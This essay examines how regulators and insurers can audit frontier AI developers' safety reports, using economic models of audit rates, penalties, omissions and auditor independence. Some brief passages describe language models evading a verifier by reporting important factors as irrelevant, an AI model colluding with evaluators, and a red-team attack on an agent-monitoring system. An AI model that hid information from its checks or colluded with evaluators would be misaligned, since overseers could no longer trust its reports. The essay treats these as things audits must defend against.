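Economists have studied since the 1970s how to get honest reports when checking them is expensive. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) traces this work from Townsend (1979), in which lenders must pay to verify a borrower's returns, to Border and Sobel (1987), in which audits deter people from under-reporting their wealth. The auditor in these models doesn't need to check everyone and can ignore reports that nobody would have a reason to fake.

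Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give a formula for how often to check each kind of report. To hold the profit from a false report down to *u*, the auditor must check it with probability

(value of the report − *u*) / penalty.

In an invented example, developers declare their system's risk as high, medium or low, and a lower declared risk earns a more valuable licence. The penalty for a false declaration is €100 million, and every audit finds the true risk. A high-risk developer can get €2 million by declaring honestly, so *u* is €2 million.

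| Declared risk | Value of the licence | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| High | €2 million | 0% |
| Medium | €10 million | 8% |
| Low | €50 million | 48% |

If 100 developers make each declaration, the auditor needs 56 audits. Spreading those audits evenly would give every developer about a 19% chance of being audited. A high-risk developer that declared a low risk would then expect €31 million, so it would lie. The auditor should therefore concentrate on the most flattering declarations, even though most of the developers making them may be honest.

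Auditing is easier when the penalty grows with the benefit of lying. Das and colleagues mention that China fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover. If the penalty in the example were ten times the value of the licence, the auditor would need to check 8% of medium-risk declarations and 9.6% of low-risk ones. With a fixed maximum fine, as in Illinois, the auditor has to check a larger share of declarations as the benefit of lying grows.

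If the threat of an audit deters false reports, the auditor will spend most of its time confirming that developers told the truth. A legislature looking for savings may then cut the auditor's budget, which would remove the threat. The results on random checks in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) therefore depend on a government that commits to the audit rate in advance and can collect its fines.

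The model by Das and colleagues also assumes a very large number of applicants. Only about a dozen companies develop frontier AI, so a regulator can audit all of them every year, as Illinois plans to do. The auditor must still choose which of the hundreds of claims in a report to examine, and by the same reasoning should start with those the developer would gain most from misstating.

### The smallest penalty, and when none is enough

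In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) works out the penalties for a company that insures its AI agent. The insurer charges for each risky action, but charges less if the company declares that it runs a reliable model, so the company may be tempted to declare the reliable model and run a worse one. At the end of the contract, the insurer compares the agent's failure rates with the rates it would expect from the declared model, and fines the company if they don't fit.

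In Chen's example, an agent issues $1,000 in refunds. The insurer charges $500 for the reliable model and $700 for the unreliable one, so a false declaration saves $200. If the insurer has a 30% chance of noticing it, the fine must be at least $200/0.3, or about $667, to offset that saving.

With more than two models, the fine for a false declaration has to deter every company that might make one. Chen proves that the smallest sufficient fine can be found by dividing each company's gain from lying by its chance of being detected, then taking the largest result. Suppose a false declaration would save the owner of a third model only $100, but that model behaves so much like the reliable one that the insurer would notice the difference only 5% of the time. The fine would have to rise to $2,000. A lie that gains little can therefore require a larger fine than one that gains more, if it is harder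 to detect.

As the chance of detection approaches zero, the fine needed to deter a profitable false declaration grows without limit. If the insurer has no chance of detecting the lie, no fine is large enough. Chen gives three possible responses: improve the checks until there is some chance of detection, remove the declaration from the list of options, or accept that some companies will lie.

Suppose a developer claims in a safety report that its testers tried hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, but has no records of the testing. A regulator could require complete logs from now on, or forbid developers to make the claim without them. If it does neither, it should give the claim no weight. Forbidding the claim without logs seems best where logs are practical, because a developer that did the work can easily keep them.

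Chen's result depends on the insurer never accusing an honest company. This is unrealistic because even a reliable model can have several failures by chance. The 30% chance of detection is also an assumption, and the real figure would be hard to estimate because nobody knows how many lies auditors miss.

### Manipulation of what nobody checks

Auditing one figure well can lead people to put less effort into everything else. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in 1991 with a model of an employee who divides time between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

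Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers, who can work on failures that an auditor counts or search for new kinds of failure that nobody counts. On either task, the first engineer prevents ten accidents a year, the second nine, and so on down to one for the tenth. Five engineers on each task prevent 40 accidents of each kind, or 80 in total. If the developer is rewarded only for the audited figure, it will move all ten engineers to that task. The published figure will then rise from 40 to 55, but the total will fall from 80 to 55 because nobody is preventing the other kind of accident.

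When tasks compete for the same people's time, Holmström and Milgrom recommend weaker rewards for the measurable task, or giving the tasks to different people and rewarding only one group by results. A developer could fund a separate team to look for new failures and pay its members the same whatever they find. An auditor can't easily judge how well the team searches, but can check whether the developer has moved its staff to other work.

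A developer can also leave cases out of the figure itself. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, describes a system in which AI models review computer code and a filter discards some of their findings. The reported error rate is

wrong findings kept / all findings kept.

Discarding a wrong finding lowers this error rate without making the models any better at reviewing code. Suppose they produce 100 findings, ten of them wrong. If the filter discards 30 findings, including eight of the wrong ones, the error rate falls from 10% to 2/70, or 2.9%. But the filter has also discarded 22 real defects, and a system that discarded none could have the same error rate.

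Kwon concedes that the arithmetic is nearly trivial, and the evidence comes from a single organisation. The case study is most useful for its examples of accidental counting errors. Kwon's software once recorded all 24 pairs of runs as complete when only two had output from every model the plan required. In another comparison, treating three repeats of eight cases as 24 independent results gave a *p*-value of 0.017, which looks statistically significant, but it rose to 0.0625 after Kwon corrected for the repeats.

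Chen found a related problem with agents whose instructions are too garbled to carry out. A carelessly written insurance contract would record no damage and charge nothing, as if the agent had behaved safely. In the larger of two test runs, this happened at a rate of about 36% with the model Kimi-K2.5. Chen proposes a fee for each such failure, large enough that a company can't save money by running a broken agent.

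Kwon proposes treating a result as incomplete until someone has audited the discarded cases. With random sampling, this takes fairly little work. If a developer discards 200 test results and ten of them are dangerous failures, an auditor who examines 60 at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one. The penalty needed to deter a $50 million lie then falls from $500 million to about $51 million. The auditor must draw the sample from a log that the developer can't edit, because the developer could otherwise delete the ten failures first.

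Auditors also make omissions easier when they let a report determine what they check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies language models that state which factors influenced their answers. If a verifier checks mainly the factors reported as important, a model can avoid scrutiny by reporting an important factor as irrelevant. Reserving 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the report made honesty more rewarding than complete suppression in almost all cases. For a safety audit, this means reserving some time for subjects the developer never mentioned.

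### When silence counts as bad news

A developer may prefer to publish nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that silence shouldn't help, because rational customers will treat it as bad news. Suppose five developers have failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and each can prove its rate. If all stay silent, customers assume the average of 3%, so the developers at 1% and 2% do better by publishing. The average among the other three is then 4%, so the developer at 3% publishes too. That leaves an average of 4.5%, so the developer at 4% also publishes. Customers can then infer that the one silent developer has a rate of 5%.

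The argument holds only if developers can withhold results but not falsify them, and publishing costs them little. Customers must also know that each developer has a result, and be sceptical enough to assume the worst when it is withheld. Many people in the experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin were not that sceptical.

The chain breaks if some developers might have no result to publish. Suppose each of the five has a 50% chance of never having run the test, so customers can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding a result. The developers with failure rates of 4% and 5% will stay silent even if they have results. Customers who reason perfectly will then estimate a silent developer's failure rate at about 3.4%, which makes the worst developer look better than it is.

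Voluntary AI reports don't meet all of these conditions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

An omission is hardest to interpret when every company makes it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared model reports with the STREAM standard for chemical and biological testing and found seven criteria that none of them met. For instance, no report included sample questions or stated what evidence would disprove its conclusions about the model's capabilities. Sample questions might help an attacker, so their absence is weak evidence of anything. It is harder to think of an innocent reason for not stating what would disprove the conclusions, but customers can't punish one company for an omission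 that all its rivals share.

A regulator can learn more from a developer's silence by requiring it to say, yes or no, whether it ran each test on a standard list. A developer with a bad result would then have to admit that the result exists or lie, and an auditor could check the answer against computing records. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* treats redactions similarly. Developers may black out sensitive passages, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and the auditor can read the full text.

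### Who would do the detecting?

Brundage and colleagues propose a profession of frontier AI auditors with access to confidential information, and define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second, which gives auditors deeper access and a wider view of the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Regulators should therefore assume that, for the next few years, a company determined to lie has a good chance of escaping detection.

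Auditors also need a reason to report what they find. The Illinois law bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result. But an auditor that wants to be hired again may still be lenient with the developer that pays it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a public body to supervise auditors. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress have drafted a bill under which the federal government would license auditing organisations, and that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

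*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing evaluators inside companies with much the same access as employees. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, which suggests that outsiders had been missing a lot. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

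The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want the arrangement to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Continuous evaluation would help detect false reports, because a company that knows when evaluators are coming can make its practices look better before they arrive.

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes giving much of this work to AI. A public agency or its contractor would run several AI evaluators with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The evaluators would forecast the probability of precisely defined events over the next one to twelve months. One of Abaluck's examples is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people within a year of a particular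 model's release. If the forecast rose above a set level, the regulator would step in, most likely by pausing development until the forecast fell again.

To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in a sealed environment and release only their probabilities, plus explanations for the regulator. The agency would use models from different sources and keep their identities secret, which would make it harder for a developer's own model to collude with them.

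The plan's main attraction is that the developer no longer supplies the forecast, but it can still influence the forecast by hiding information. Abaluck recommends regular audits of the data and escalating penalties for deliberate concealment, including heavy fines, criminal charges and loss of permission to train or release frontier models. Losing that permission would cost a company far more than Illinois's $1 million, so it could deter concealment even if the chance of detection were fairly low.

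There isn't yet enough evidence that the forecasts would be accurate. Abaluck finds that by 2025–26 the best language models were about as accurate as the median member of the public had been in 2024, but less accurate than proven expert forecasters. Those comparisons didn't involve inside information, which might help the models considerably. Abaluck would first test the evaluators on events that happen often, such as model release dates and benchmark results. The plan doesn't specify what level of risk should trigger a pause.

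Using the forecasts to direct human auditors would be a safer way to begin. If a developer published a risk estimate of 0.1% and the evaluators estimated 2%, the regulator would know where to look first. A bad forecast would waste some of the auditors' time but wouldn't stop anyone's research.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Catching false reports doesn't deter them if nothing happens afterwards. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and independent organisations. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Governments had documented some use of 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, but took binding action on only one.

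The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing, because a company may fix a problem without saying so or crediting the people who found it. But customers and regulators can't rely on fixes they don't know about, and a developer that expects no reaction to a bad finding has little reason to fear one.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish which of the evaluators' recommendations they will adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. A regulator could require developers to reply this way by a deadline. Anyone can see whether a reply has appeared, so a missing one would almost certainly be detected, and a fine only slightly larger than the benefit of staying silent would be enough to deter silence.
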